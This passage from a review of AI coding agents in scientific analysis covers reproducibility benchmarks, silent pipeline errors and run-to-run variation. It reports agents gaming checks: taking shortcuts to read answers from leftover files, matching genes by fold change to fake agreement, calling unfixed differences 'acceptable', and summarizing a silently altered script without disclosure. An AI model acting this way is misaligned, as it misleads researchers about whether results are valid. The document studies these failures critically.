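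The evidence is mixed on whether agents use as wide a range of methods as people do. All 150 of these agents fitted a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams chose, although the wording of the instructions may have favoured a trend. But on the immigration data, *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that the methods in 20 runs of Codex were as diverse as the human teams', and that Claude Code produced nearly three times as many specifications.

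In a large study, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents investigate whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index, along with questions about coffee, social media and immigration. Each agent ran on Sonnet 4.6 and had a short persona, such as a believer or a sceptic. It fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. On the gut question, believers reported larger effects than sceptics. On immigration, the gap between opposing personas was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the team shuffled the data to destroy any real relationship, so the agents' choices alone can produce a gap.

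*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* also gave agents an anti-immigration prior, which changed their methods but not the overall estimates or the verdicts. The results may conflict because of differences in how many models the agents tried. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the gap was close to zero in the first round, grew as the agents tried more models, and widened again when they picked one.

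### A fault or a measurement

The many-analyst studies mostly treat this spread as information. If several defensible analyses give different answers, a single p-value overstates what the data can support, and running many agents shows by how much. Miao and colleagues turn this into a number. Let $T(A)$ be the result that analysis $A$ gives on the fixed dataset, with $A$ drawn at random from the analyses that pass review. The m-value of a reported result $t_0$ is

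$$m(t_0) = 2\min\{\Pr[T(A) \le t_0],\ \Pr[T(A) \ge t_0]\}$$

A p-value measures how unusual a result would be if the data were random and the analysis fixed, while the m-value treats the data as fixed and the analysis as random. If only 1.5% of the acceptable analyses give a result as negative as the published one, $m$ is 0.03, and a reader may wonder how the researchers arrived at that analysis. For the immigration question, the range that covers 95% of the results from the agents' analyses was 2.8 times as wide as a typical 95% confidence interval, so the choice of analysis was a larger source of uncertainty than the sample.

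The opposing view is that a tool is faulty if it gives different answers to the same question. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* points out that in regulated work, such as monitoring drug safety, a system must give consistent output before it can be approved. This view is more persuasive in bioinformatics than in social science because many steps have a right answer. A read came from one place in the genome, and a patient either carries a variant or does not. When two runs of an agent give different answers to such a question, at least one is wrong. In the microscopy tasks, where the answers were known, the runs differed mostly in how accurate they were.

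The meaning of a difference between runs depends on its cause. If some runs use dollars and others use shares because the request was ambiguous, they answer different questions, and the researcher needs to resolve the disagreement by saying which one was meant. Similarly, when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one of the human teams, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's own. In the RNA-seq study, with five people per group, there may be no clearly correct answer about whether to adjust for sex, so a gene that passes with the adjustment and fails without it is uncertain. If a run used a database of viruses to classify bacteria, its result is not evidence about the biology, and the frequency of such runs measures only how often the agent makes that error.

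These cases are hard to tell apart at scale. Miao and colleagues counted an analysis as acceptable if it passed a review for major errors. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of a three-person expert panel passed 78% of a sample. But the reviewers saw a structured summary of each analysis, which would not show a swapped label or a wrong file, and the human experts agreed with one another only modestly. The auditor in the study by Bertran and colleagues read every command and rejected far more, although many of the rejected analyses came from agents told to look for supporting evidence. Fixed checklists also have gaps. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from one set of AI analyses did not fit the list of choices the researchers had drawn up.

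The spread of results across repeated runs depends on the model, the harness and the prompt, so even a large number of runs is not a neutral sample of everything a competent scientist might do. Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference set with another company's agent and got very similar m-values, which is some reassurance, but two agents can miss the same problem. For example, a hundred agents given the mouse ENCODE count table, with no record of which samples were sequenced together, would probably agree that the samples group by species, and the published claim would then have an unremarkable m-value.

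## Agents that rerun and repair published analyses

An agent whose own results vary from run to run may still make other people's work easier to reproduce. Much published analysis code no longer runs, often because of simple problems such as a missing package, which agents are good at fixing. The agent can also compare its output with the published results, which it can't do for a new analysis.

### How often published code ran before agents

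In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) searched a large archive of biomedical papers for Jupyter notebooks (files that hold code together with its output) on GitHub. A program then tried to rebuild each Python notebook's software environment and run the notebook without human help.

| Stage reached | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 |
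| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Listed their packages in a standard file | 15,817 |
| All listed packages installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave identical results | 879 |

Only about 4% of the Python notebooks reached the last row. Nearly nine in ten notebooks crashed even when all the listed packages installed. Samuel and Mietchen attribute most of the failures to poorly documented dependencies. For instance, if an author lists a package without its version, the installer may fetch a newer version that doesn't work with the old code.

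*Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* describes an earlier test of notebooks on GitHub, in which 24% ran and 4% gave the original results. Missing packages and missing files were among the most common errors. A missing-file error can mean the author never shared the data, or the code contains a hard-coded path to a folder on the author's computer.

Manual work can fix many software installation failures. In *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues cite a study of 98 tools for omics, the large-scale measurement of genes, RNA or proteins. Using the instructions provided, 57% of the tools failed to install, but only 28% still failed after manual work. Each failure took about 70 extra minutes on average, work that an agent might take over.

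### How an agent restores an old analysis

Suppose a 2015 paper comes with an R script, a README file and a count table. The agent reads all three, lists the packages that the script loads, and builds an environment with versions from around 2015. It runs the script, reads the first error message and makes a repair, such as correcting a path, installing a system library or replacing a function that a package no longer includes. It repeats this until the script finishes, then looks in the output for the number that the paper reports.

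Some repairs change the method. Before version 1.16, DESeq2 shrank uncertain fold changes by default, and later versions do not. If the agent installs a current version because the old one won't compile, the script may run without errors but print different fold changes. An agent can also get past a crash by dropping the sample that caused it or filling missing values with zeros. Each of these repairs removes the error message, and only someone who reads the edits will know that the analysis has changed.

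Replacing unavailable software is even riskier. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent try to reproduce papers that relied on Joinpoint, a US National Cancer Institute program for finding changes in trends (*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*). Joinpoint was not available, so the agent approximated it. The team blamed such approximations for 28 claims that failed to reproduce. These cases were visible because the numbers came out wrong, but an approximation that happened to land near the published value would pass unnoticed.

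### CORE-Bench

The best-known test of this kind of restoration is *CORE-Bench* (2024), which has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent has to run a paper's code and answer questions about the output. At launch, the developers' agent scored 60% on the easiest of three levels. On the hardest level, the agent gets the README, code and data but no container recipe or run instructions. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% on that level and GPT-5 26.7%, both using the CORE-Agent harness.

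By June 2026 the hardest level was close to solved. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a corrected version with 39 tasks in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, and the next four agents tied at 97.4%. GPT-5, which had earlier failed most tasks, scored 84.6% in Codex CLI. The harness probably accounts for much of that improvement, since GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent on the same tasks.

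Nadgir and colleagues read the traces of successful agents and found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20. A shortcut typically let the agent read the answer from an output file that the paper's authors had left in the folder, without rerunning anything. Weaker agents rarely got far enough to expose these problems.

The same team ran a small randomised trial on 20 machine learning and social science papers, in which working with an agent more than halved the time people needed to reproduce a result. The true saving is probably larger, since a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit unfinished. In repeated tests of five GPT models, the agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and that confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

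*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench draws its papers from Code Ocean, a platform for runnable research code, and so favours projects that were already reproducible. An agent with a perfect score on the benchmark might still be unable to repair most of the notebooks that crashed for Samuel and Mietchen. If an author never shared the data, an agent can't repair the analysis.

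### Omics studies from raw data

Agents do much worse when they have to rebuild the analysis from a description. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the raw data from 20 published studies, most of them on RNA, along with written instructions naming the tools, parameters and filters. The agents had to produce 138 files in total, such as count tables and lists of differentially expressed genes.

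A program compared each file with the published one and multiplied the component scores. For a count table, the components are agreement on genes, agreement on samples and concordance of the values. A table with scores of 0.95, 1 and 0.84 gets 0.798, just below the pass mark of 0.8. The team set that mark after experts judged which of 25 files kept the original biological meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol came first, with an average of 48% of files passing per task, and Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 were within two percentage points. On studies with more than 100 GB of raw data, the average across models was 10%.

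Agents do better with human help. In *Omics data discovery agents* (Hutton and Meyer, 2026), agents reanalysed three protein studies and two RNA-seq studies from raw data. All five reanalyses finished, and per-sample correlations with the original measurements ranged from 0.85 to 0.997. Every gene or protein that was significant in both the original analysis and the reanalysis changed in the same direction. But every reanalysis needed some human intervention, such as a different software version, a converted file format or a decision about normalisation. The sample was also only five studies, which the researchers chose themselves, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate for the literature.

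*HeurekaBench* (2026) gives a rougher idea of that rate, though with older models. It drew ten candidate findings from each of 22 recent single-cell papers in *Nature* and *Cell* journals, all with public code and data. Its system reproduced 41 of the 220 findings, from 13 papers. With more information, it might have reproduced some of the others.

The largest 2026 test in medicine used cancer registry records instead of sequencing data. Liu and colleagues split 20 papers into 2,190 claims and gave each paper and the registry data to an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims, with a number counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published value. Of the 420 claims that failed, 60% failed because of the data. For example, the registry had dropped Detroit from its standard releases in 2022, so some of the original patient groups were no longer in the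 data. The team attributed 11% of the failures to vague descriptions in the papers and another 11% to mistakes by the agent. A failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence against a paper unless somebody finds out why it failed.

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 93 tasks in 12 research areas. The best agent earned 59% of the partial credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks. Agents could often build a plausible model and run it, but were weakest at validating the result.

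### ReplicatorBench

All of these tests use the original data. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) introduced ReplicatorBench, which evaluates whether an agent can test a published claim on new data. Its 39 studies come from the social and behavioural sciences, but the gap it measures between running code and reaching the right conclusion also matters in bioinformatics. Human teams had already tried to replicate every claim. Twenty of the replications met the criteria for success and 19 did not, so an agent that always confirmed the published result would be right only about half the time.

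*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós et al., 2026) divides a replication into three stages. In extraction, the agent records 24 facts about the original study and searches the web for suitable new data. In generation, it writes a plan, then prepares and runs the analysis. In interpretation, it compares the new result with criteria fixed beforehand and gives a verdict. The benchmark has 3,128 checkpoints, most of which GPT-4o graded against the human teams' documents. For execution, GPT-4o instead checked the logs for signs that the agent had completed ten required steps.

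The scores below are out of 100. The data-search column gives the percentage of 19 studies for which the agent found every source the human team had used.

| Model | Extract facts | Find all data | Plan | Execute | Interpret | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64 | 16 | 79 | 95 | 91 | 77 |
| o3 | 61 | 16 | 84 | 95 | 95 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 11 | 77 | 80 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 16 | 69 | 69 | 87 | 49 |

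Finding data was by far the weakest step, but it did not lower the later scores because the team supplied the correct data for the remaining stages. o3 scored 95 for both execution and interpretation but still got a third of the verdicts wrong. The interpretation score averages 13 items, so an agent can do well on it while missing the item that decides the verdict. These models are old, and newer ones would probably score higher.

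In the benchmark's main test, agents had to translate scripts from other languages into Python, a common repair that avoids many installation problems. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with running the original code and found that translation often produced more successful runs but not more reliable verdicts. Some translations changed the numbers, and the agents used the wrong numbers in their conclusions.

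### OpenAI's report on modernising scientific software

Agents can also repair the tools that many analyses share. A field report by Li and colleagues, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes eight such projects. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it sells coding agents and employs the two authors who coordinated the report. The teams described their own projects after finishing them, and Li and colleagues did not independently reproduce all the results. The examples are therefore a favourable selection, although the teams are frank about what went wrong.

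STAR, the aligner from the RNA-seq example, is no longer actively maintained. One project used Anthropic's Claude Code to write a replacement in Rust, called rustar-aligner. To check equivalence, the team ran both programs on the same 10,000 yeast reads and compared each read's position, its pattern of matches and gaps, and several quality fields. Excluding ties that STAR breaks at random, about 99.8% of single-end and 99.9% of paired-end results agreed.

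Progress had stalled at about 90%. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing one made the test results worse, and the agent kept undoing its own fixes. The team got past this by letting the agent add debugging output to STAR itself and follow individual reads through both programs. One recurring mistake, using "greater than or equal to" where STAR uses "greater than", rarely affected the output.

Trials inside nf-core/rnaseq also showed that quality scores were off by 33 and that missing fields worsened Salmon's estimates of gene activity. The yeast comparison alone was a weak test because a human sample has thousands of times as many reads. Yeast genes also contain few introns, so few of the reads would have needed the spliced alignment that STAR was designed for.

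The other project, RustQC, combined 15 quality-control tools from nf-core/rnaseq into one program. Its developer, Philip Ewels, who first wrote that pipeline, checked the new code by comparing outputs rather than reading it line by line. He ran the pipeline with the old tools and again with RustQC, on real data from several organisms, and automated tests flagged any change in a value, column or filename. The first version took days, and matching the old output took another month. The agent had usually detected the remaining differences but tended to label them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" instead of fixing them. On a sample of 186 million reads, RustQC cut the combined running time from 15 hours 34 minutes to under 15 minutes, with numerically equivalent output.

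Li and colleagues consider long-term maintenance an open problem. Easily produced rewrites could split users between near-identical programs, none of them thoroughly validated. The STAR team handed its version to scverse, an established software community, so it would not depend on one person. FastQC's developer did not want a Rust version to replace the original, so Ewels contributed the same threefold speed-up to the existing Java program.

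These projects should help future studies more than old ones. Anyone who wants to reproduce a 2019 paper exactly still needs the 2019 version of STAR. Li and colleagues estimate that modernised software could make 69 to 280 more analyses runnable per 1,000 attempts, but they assume that agents would prevent a quarter to a half of persistent failures, a share that none of the case studies measured.

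### From a matching number to a correct finding

An agent can match a published result by using that result in its own analysis. *Standardizing RNA-seq Analysis of Fungal Pathogens Using BRC-Analytics and Agentic AI* (Nekrutenko, Callan and colleagues, 2025) used Claude Code to reanalyse two papers on a pathogenic yeast whose gene tags had changed between genome versions. Comparing the old and new fold changes required mapping the old tags to the new ones. The agent proposed pairing each published gene with whichever gene had the most similar fold change in the new analysis.

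The two sets of fold changes then agreed almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.9996, but only 2 of the 203 pairs were the same gene. A yeast has thousands of genes, so there is nearly always one with a similar value. The team found the error by checking the pairs against the official list of old tags, and protein sequences confirmed that list. Correcting the pairs lowered $R^2$ to 0.94. The original paper's main finding, a steep fall in the activity of one gene, still held.

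Ordinary repairs can have the same effect, though it is harder to notice. If a paper leaves five choices unstated, each with two plausible options, there are 32 possible analyses. An agent that can see the published number may try several and keep the closest match. The agent in the cancer registry study had the full paper, including its results, so its 77.4% may be somewhat too high, although a second agent also checked the method behind each claim.

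Hiding the published results from the agent is a better design. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), one part of the system extracted the methods from 48 social science papers. The agents that wrote the new analysis received those methods and the data, but never saw the paper, its code or its results. They still recovered most of the published results, though success varied widely between models and papers. In BixBench3, a separate model blocked web requests that could have led to the original paper or its processed data. Neither precaution stops a model from recalling a paper in its training data, which is partly why *HeurekaBench* used only papers from 2024 and 2025.

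Even an honestly reproduced finding can be wrong, as the mouse ENCODE study showed. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that BixBench3 inherits any errors in its source papers, so an agent could lose marks for correcting one.

Reproducing an analysis makes further testing easier, because researchers can change one choice and run it again. Liu and colleagues had agents do this for the 579 findings that had fully reproduced, changing choices such as the definition of the patient group or the statistical model. The agents flagged 55 findings (9.5%) as open to a major change. Experts reviewed ten of these and decided that nine did not show a consequential change under a defensible alternative, while the tenth needed more work. This is encouraging for these papers, but the test can only detect problems that one of the proposed alternatives would reveal. If the registry had recorded a treatment wrongly,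 for example, every version of the analysis would contain the same error.

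## Errors in single steps that trigger no warning

A new analysis has no published answer to compare with, so the user has to find mistakes without one. Mistakes that stop the pipeline are easy to notice, but others let it finish with a wrong result.

### Crashes and silent errors

Agents can often fix a crash because the error message contains information about what failed. A silent error lets the pipeline finish but produces plausible, wrong output.

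Gilad and Mizrahi-Man may have found a small error of this kind in the mouse ENCODE study, in addition to the batch problem. The original paper compared about 15,106 pairs of matching human and mouse genes, but they could extract only 14,744 from the same source list. The last two columns of that list give the number of human and mouse genes in each group, and the analysis needed rows where both numbers were 1. A search that accepts any number beginning with 1 in the final column, including 10 and 12, gives 15,104 pairs, close to the original count. Such a search produces no error message, and 15,104 is a plausible number of genes.

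Silent errors are also common in the agents' own software. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) sorted bug reports for two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, and two toolkits for building agents. Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 reports. In some, the agent lost track of the task and stopped early, which looked like normal completion unless the user inspected the files. Bug reports probably understate the problem, since users can report only the silent errors they notice.

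The databases that agents query can also fail silently. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, tested 15 biological databases using an agent that ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and reached them through ToolUniverse, a software layer that connects agents to scientific tools. In 91 of 198 test cases, a query appeared to succeed but its results omitted or distorted information needed to answer the question. For example, a database may return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as the full set. This is not a typical failure rate, because the team looked for databases with suspected problems. Most of the faults were in the databases' programming interfaces or in the code connecting them to the agent. The agent generally disclosed outages and refused logins, but often did not mention that results might be incomplete.

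### Silent errors in the RNA-seq pipeline

Most of the errors below could occur in the study of five patients and five healthy people. The exception is treating each cell as if it were a separate person, which can happen only with single-cell data.

| Error | What the output looks like | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched genome or annotation versions | Full count table, with some genes far too high or low | Compare versions and checksums of all reference files |
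| Wrong strand setting | Full table with inflated weak genes, or a nearly empty one | Test the strand of a small sample of reads |
| Swapped sample labels | Ordinary gene list with weaker effects | Compare recorded sex with sex-specific genes |
| Gene names turned into dates | A few rows named "1-Mar" or 44256 | Sort the gene column |
| Batch confounded with group | Long, convincing gene list | Tabulate batch against group |
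| Cells treated as people | Thousands of genes with tiny p-values | Count the people; shuffle their labels and retest |
| Wrong enrichment background | Too many significant pathways | Compare the background with the genes detected |

A gene's coordinates can change when a new version of the genome is released. *Where in the genome are we?* describes a gene whose position moved by almost two million bases between two versions of the human genome. Looking up another gene's old coordinates in a newer version returned a different gene.

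Combining counts from different pipeline versions has a similar effect. In *Harmonizing and integrating the NCI Genomic Data Commons*, Hung, Fukuda and colleagues (2025) examined a US cancer database that had updated its annotation and counting method. After the update, one gene's count in a leukaemia sample went from 7 reads to 2,536. The team also took three healthy blood samples from another project and compared their published counts with counts from the cancer database's pipeline. The two sets correlated at 0.99 or higher, but DESeq2 found 625 "differentially expressed" genes between them, all false because the samples were the same. When the team compared leukaemia with healthy blood using the published counts, five of the top ten genes ranked that high only because of the pipeline mismatch. They dropped by more than 10,000 places once the same pipeline had processed both groups.

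File names are a poor guide to versions. *FAIR Header Reference genome* points out that a genome file in the usual FASTA format contains no record of its origin, and that anyone can rename or overwrite it. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is more reliable, although opening the file in a Windows text editor can change the checksum. *Tximeta* (Love, Soneson and colleagues, 2020) instead uses checksums of the reference sequences to identify which reference an RNA-seq analysis used. For coordinate files with no recorded genome version, *Genome build information is an essential part of genomic track files* offers a tool that infers the version. The tool was right for 98.2% of 223 test files, but it can't identify the version if the coordinates fit more than one.

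The damage from a wrong strand setting depends on the mistake. Signal and Kahlke (2022), in *how_are_we_stranded_here*, cite evidence that treating a stranded library as unstranded can produce over 10% false positives and over 6% false negatives among differentially expressed genes. The count table still looks complete. *Identifying inaccuracies in gene expression estimates from unstranded RNA-seq data* reports that the errors mostly affect genes with low expression, because a few reads from a gene on the opposite strand can inflate their counts. Setting the wrong strand direction can lose more than 95% of reads, which is easy to notice by checking the totals.

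Signal and Kahlke's tool aligns 200,000 reads and calculates the share that fit the more common orientation, which is near 1 for stranded data and near 0.5 for unstranded data. The test takes under 45 seconds once the index exists. In 7 of 60 published studies, its result differed from what the paper reported.

Swapped labels weaken a result without making it look strange. In a comparison of five patients with five healthy people, swapping the labels of one person from each group reduces the average difference between the groups to 60% of its true size and increases the spread within each group. Sex-specific genes such as *XIST*, which is normally active in women and not in men, can reveal some swaps. *Whose sample is it anyway?* found at least one mismatch between recorded sex and gene activity in nearly half of the datasets it checked. *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in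 publicly available expression data* estimated that 2% of human samples and 52% of human studies were affected. The true rate of mix-ups is probably higher, because this check can't detect a swap between two people of the same sex.

Excel and Google Sheets turn gene names such as *MARCH1* and *SEPT1* into dates. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) found this error in 30.9% of 11,117 articles with gene lists in Excel files. In about 16% of a sample of affected files, the dates had become five-digit numbers, which is how spreadsheets store dates internally. Sorting the gene column brings both the dates and the numbers to the top. A naming committee has changed the most vulnerable human gene names, so *SEPT1* is now *SEPTIN1*, but old files remain in use. *Gene Updater* found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene names that journals published in June 2022. Some original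 names can't be recovered from the date alone, because *MARC1* and *MARCH1* both become 1 March. The error usually affects only a few genes, but enrichment software will not recognise them.

Batch effects can be much larger. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes a comparison of gene activity between people of European and Asian ancestry. The researchers had produced most of the European data two years before the Asian data. According to a reanalysis, this timing probably caused more than 4,000 of the reported differences. A table of batch against group reveals the problem if someone has recorded the batches or can recover them from the read names.

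In single-cell studies, the corresponding trap is to count cells as if they were people. Cells from one person resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry much less information about a disease than 1,000 people would. Suppose every person contributes $m$ cells, and $\rho$ is the share of a gene's variance that lies between people. The variance of a group's average is then larger than a cell-by-cell test assumes by a factor of

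$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 1,000 cells per person and a $\rho$ of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, which makes the standard error 3.3 times too small.

Murphy, Fancy and Skene (2023), in *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq*, reanalysed an Alzheimer's study of about 80,000 cells from 48 people. Testing cell by cell gave 14,274 significant genes. Pseudobulk, which combines each person's cells before testing, gave 26. The original paper had not relied on the cell-level test alone, and its published list had 1,031 genes. But when Murphy and colleagues shuffled the patients' labels 100 times, which should leave almost no significant genes, the cell-level test still gave large numbers of them. It also found more genes in cell types with more cells. Pseudobulk may miss some real changes in a study of this size, but 26 is probably much closer to what data from 48 people can support.

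The last error on the list is including undetected genes in the background for over-representation analysis, which compares the significant genes with that background. If a study has $n$ significant genes and a pathway contains $K$ of the $N$ background genes, chance alone should put $nK/N$ pathway genes on the significant list. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example dataset in which the experiment detected 15,635 genes and the annotation lists 39,297. If 800 genes were significant and a pathway contained 150, chance would account for about eight pathway genes with the detected genes as the background, but only about three with the full annotation. Finding eight would then look like strong enrichment, even though chance explains it. The undetected genes could never have been significant, so they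 do not belong in the background.

Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026), in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, found 207 significant pathways in one dataset when they used the correct background. Using all annotated genes as the background added 601 false ones. In the survey by Wijesooriya and colleagues, only 8 of 197 published over-representation analyses described an appropriate background. Many of the others may have used one without saying so, but some popular web tools do not let the user supply a background.

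### Why agents make these errors

The error rates above come from human work, much of it published before agents existed, so they do not show that agents are worse. Agents may well make fewer gene-name errors, because Python and R do not convert gene names to dates as spreadsheets do. But several habits make agents prone to silent errors, and an agent can repeat the same error across many analyses in a day.

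Agents sometimes choose files by name, which is why the decoy files used by Fa and colleagues misled them. Fa and colleagues list shallow file selection and weak input validation among the weaknesses of agents that complete most steps. Choosing by name is risky with reference genomes, since the file name is often the only clue to the version.

Default settings are another source of error. The enrichment program clusterProfiler, for instance, uses every gene in the pathway database as its background unless the code supplies a list. An agent that writes the shortest working command will get the wrong background and no error message. Agents can also use their usual settings when the user has asked for different ones. In *OmicsBench*, some agents applied their own statistical filters instead of the specified ones. The most common failure for every model was to return far too many or too few results.

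When information is missing, agents tend to supply an answer rather than stop. For example, the software requires a setting for strandedness, but public sequence archives do not record it, and only 56% of the 50 papers that Signal and Kahlke examined mentioned it in their methods. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured this tendency with tools that returned well-formed but wrong numbers. Even when a warning accompanied the suspect result, agents gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. Telling them that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, although the rate ranged from 0 to 59% between models. The same permission had no effect without evidence that something was wrong, so telling an agent to be careful is not enough.

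An agent may also make repairs just to get the command to finish. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man had to edit the chromosome names in their human annotation because the names did not match those in the genome file. A common mismatch is "chr1" in one file and "1" in the other, which an agent could try to fix by deleting "chr" everywhere. This would change "chrM", the mitochondrial chromosome, to "M", but files that use "1" usually have "MT" instead. The pipeline would then run and report zero reads for every mitochondrial gene.

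If a laboratory sequenced all the patients in one batch and all the healthy people in another, DESeq2 stops with an error when the model includes both batch and group, because it can't separate their effects. Deleting the batch term clears the error and produces a full gene list, but the error was the correct outcome, since no model could have answered the question from those data. Koch and colleagues likewise count an analysis of fewer samples than the user asked for as a failure, even if it ran successfully.

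### Twenty-seven runs on one eye dataset

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tracked such errors run by run. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public dataset from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The data cover 7,802 eyes with neovascular macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, and 118,255 clinic visits over 12 years of treatment by injection. An earlier paper had analysed the same data, and its published script provided the reference results. The agent received neither the paper nor the script.

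The team set three tasks. In the first, Claude proposed research questions from the data. In the second, it received three outcomes to study, wrote a statistical plan and carried it out. In the third, it carried out a detailed plan the researchers supplied. Claude did each task in three modes: Chat, which could not run scripts on its own; Code, which could; and Cowork, which had the most freedom to choose its methods. The team ran each combination of task and mode in three separate sessions, for 27 runs in total. Eighteen of these involved an analysis, and 17 produced results.

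The outcomes were how long an eye took to reach 70 letters on a sight chart, how long it stayed at that level, and how long it took to decline to 35 letters. For each, the agent estimated a Kaplan–Meier curve, which gives the share of eyes that have not yet reached the event at each point in time. The median times were nearly identical in all 17 runs, at 2.03 to 2.04 years, 0.54 years, and 8.65 to 8.66 years respectively. A user who compared only these medians would have had no reason to doubt any of the runs.

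But many of the runs had analysed the wrong set of eyes. The reference analysis of the first outcome included 5,978 eyes. Seven of the nine runs in which Claude wrote its own plan included only 5,794, and these seven included all six runs in Chat and Code. The team traced the error in those six to a strict inequality, which excludes cases exactly on the boundary. Leaving out 184 eyes, or 3%, barely changed the medians.

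The supplied plan corrected the number of eyes in seven of the eight runs that finished, but a different error appeared. The analysis used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate of an event. The plan told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the formula and explained why, but Wu, Fu and colleagues report that the runs included it anyway. In the reference analysis, each additional five letters of starting vision raised the rate of reaching 70 letters by 43%, a hazard ratio of 1.43. Four of the eight runs gave ratios between 1.22 and 1.26. The other four gave ratios close to 1.43 despite the faulty formula, so checking only the hazard ratio would have missed the error in those runs.

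One Cowork run switched from R to Python and split the follow-up period into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. Its concordance, the share of pairs of eyes that a model ranks in the right order, was 0.867 instead of 0.749. Higher concordance is better, so the error looked like an improvement.

Good plans did not reliably lead to correct code. All nine of Claude's own plans named the right statistical methods, yet two of the best led to the worst analyses. One specified that starting vision should enter the model in steps of five letters, but the script entered it as categories and crashed. The other excluded the injection count, but the script included it. The least specific plan led to an analysis with the right number of eyes and a nearly correct hazard ratio. Nine plans are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a reviewer who approves a plan still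 needs to check the model formula in the code.

The agent also failed to test the assumptions behind its models. One run mentioned a key assumption, that each factor's effect stays constant over time, but none tested it. The reference analysis itself violated this assumption for several variables. It also ignored that two eyes can belong to one patient, which is the same kind of mistake as counting cells as people. When the team later asked explicitly for checks, 17 of 18 runs carried them out.

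The numbers in the written results nearly always matched the logs, so the agent was reporting its errors accurately. In one serious lapse, the agent corrected and reran the script with the categories after it crashed, then summarized the new results without mentioning the crash or the change. Anyone who tried to reproduce those results from the original script would have failed.

The reviewers judged eight of the 17 narrative summaries fully satisfactory, and found minor issues in seven and clinically meaningful errors in two. In one of those two, the agent claimed that the drug aflibercept was superior for the first outcome, where the original paper had found no difference between drugs. In the other, from the run with the inflated concordance, it reported that eyes with better starting vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for less time. The faulty analysis had reversed the direction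 of the effect, and the agent confidently wrote up the result instead of treating it as a sign of a mistake.

This was a small study of one model on one dataset that people had already cleaned. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may make fewer of these mistakes. Messier data could also cause errors that this test could not reveal.

### Agreement between repeats

The three Code runs that wrote their own plans made the same boundary error, arrived at the same wrong number of eyes and reported the same hazard ratio. Their plans also had nearly identical gaps. A user who ran the agent three times as a precaution would not have found the error by comparing the results.

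Repeating an analysis works well for catching random errors. If an agent has a 20% chance of making a particular error on each run, independently of the others, it will make that error in all of three runs only 0.8% of the time. But if the agent always applies the same default, and that default is wrong for 20% of datasets, every run on those datasets will be wrong, however many times the agent repeats the analysis.

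Changing the setup can help expose such errors. In the eye study, two of the three Cowork runs had the correct 5,978 eyes, so comparing modes would have revealed a disagreement. A majority vote would still have chosen the wrong number, by seven runs to two. To resolve the disagreement, someone had to compare the inequality in the code with the rule for which eyes to include.

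## How errors carry through a chain of steps

In the eye study, mistakenly leaving out 184 eyes barely changed the medians, but other early mistakes do much more harm. A pipeline's chance of reaching the right answer depends on both how reliable each step is and how the steps interact.

### The product of the steps

The simplest model assumes that the result is right only if all $n$ steps are right, and that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. If step $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, the chance that the whole pipeline is right is

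$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Ten steps that are each right 95% of the time give $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged this formula to find how long a chain a model can complete. If every step has the same reliability $p$, a model has a chance $s$ of completing about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps without a mistake. For a 50% chance of success, that is roughly 13 steps at 95% reliability, 69 at 99% and 690 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point can therefore make a model useful for chains ten times as long.

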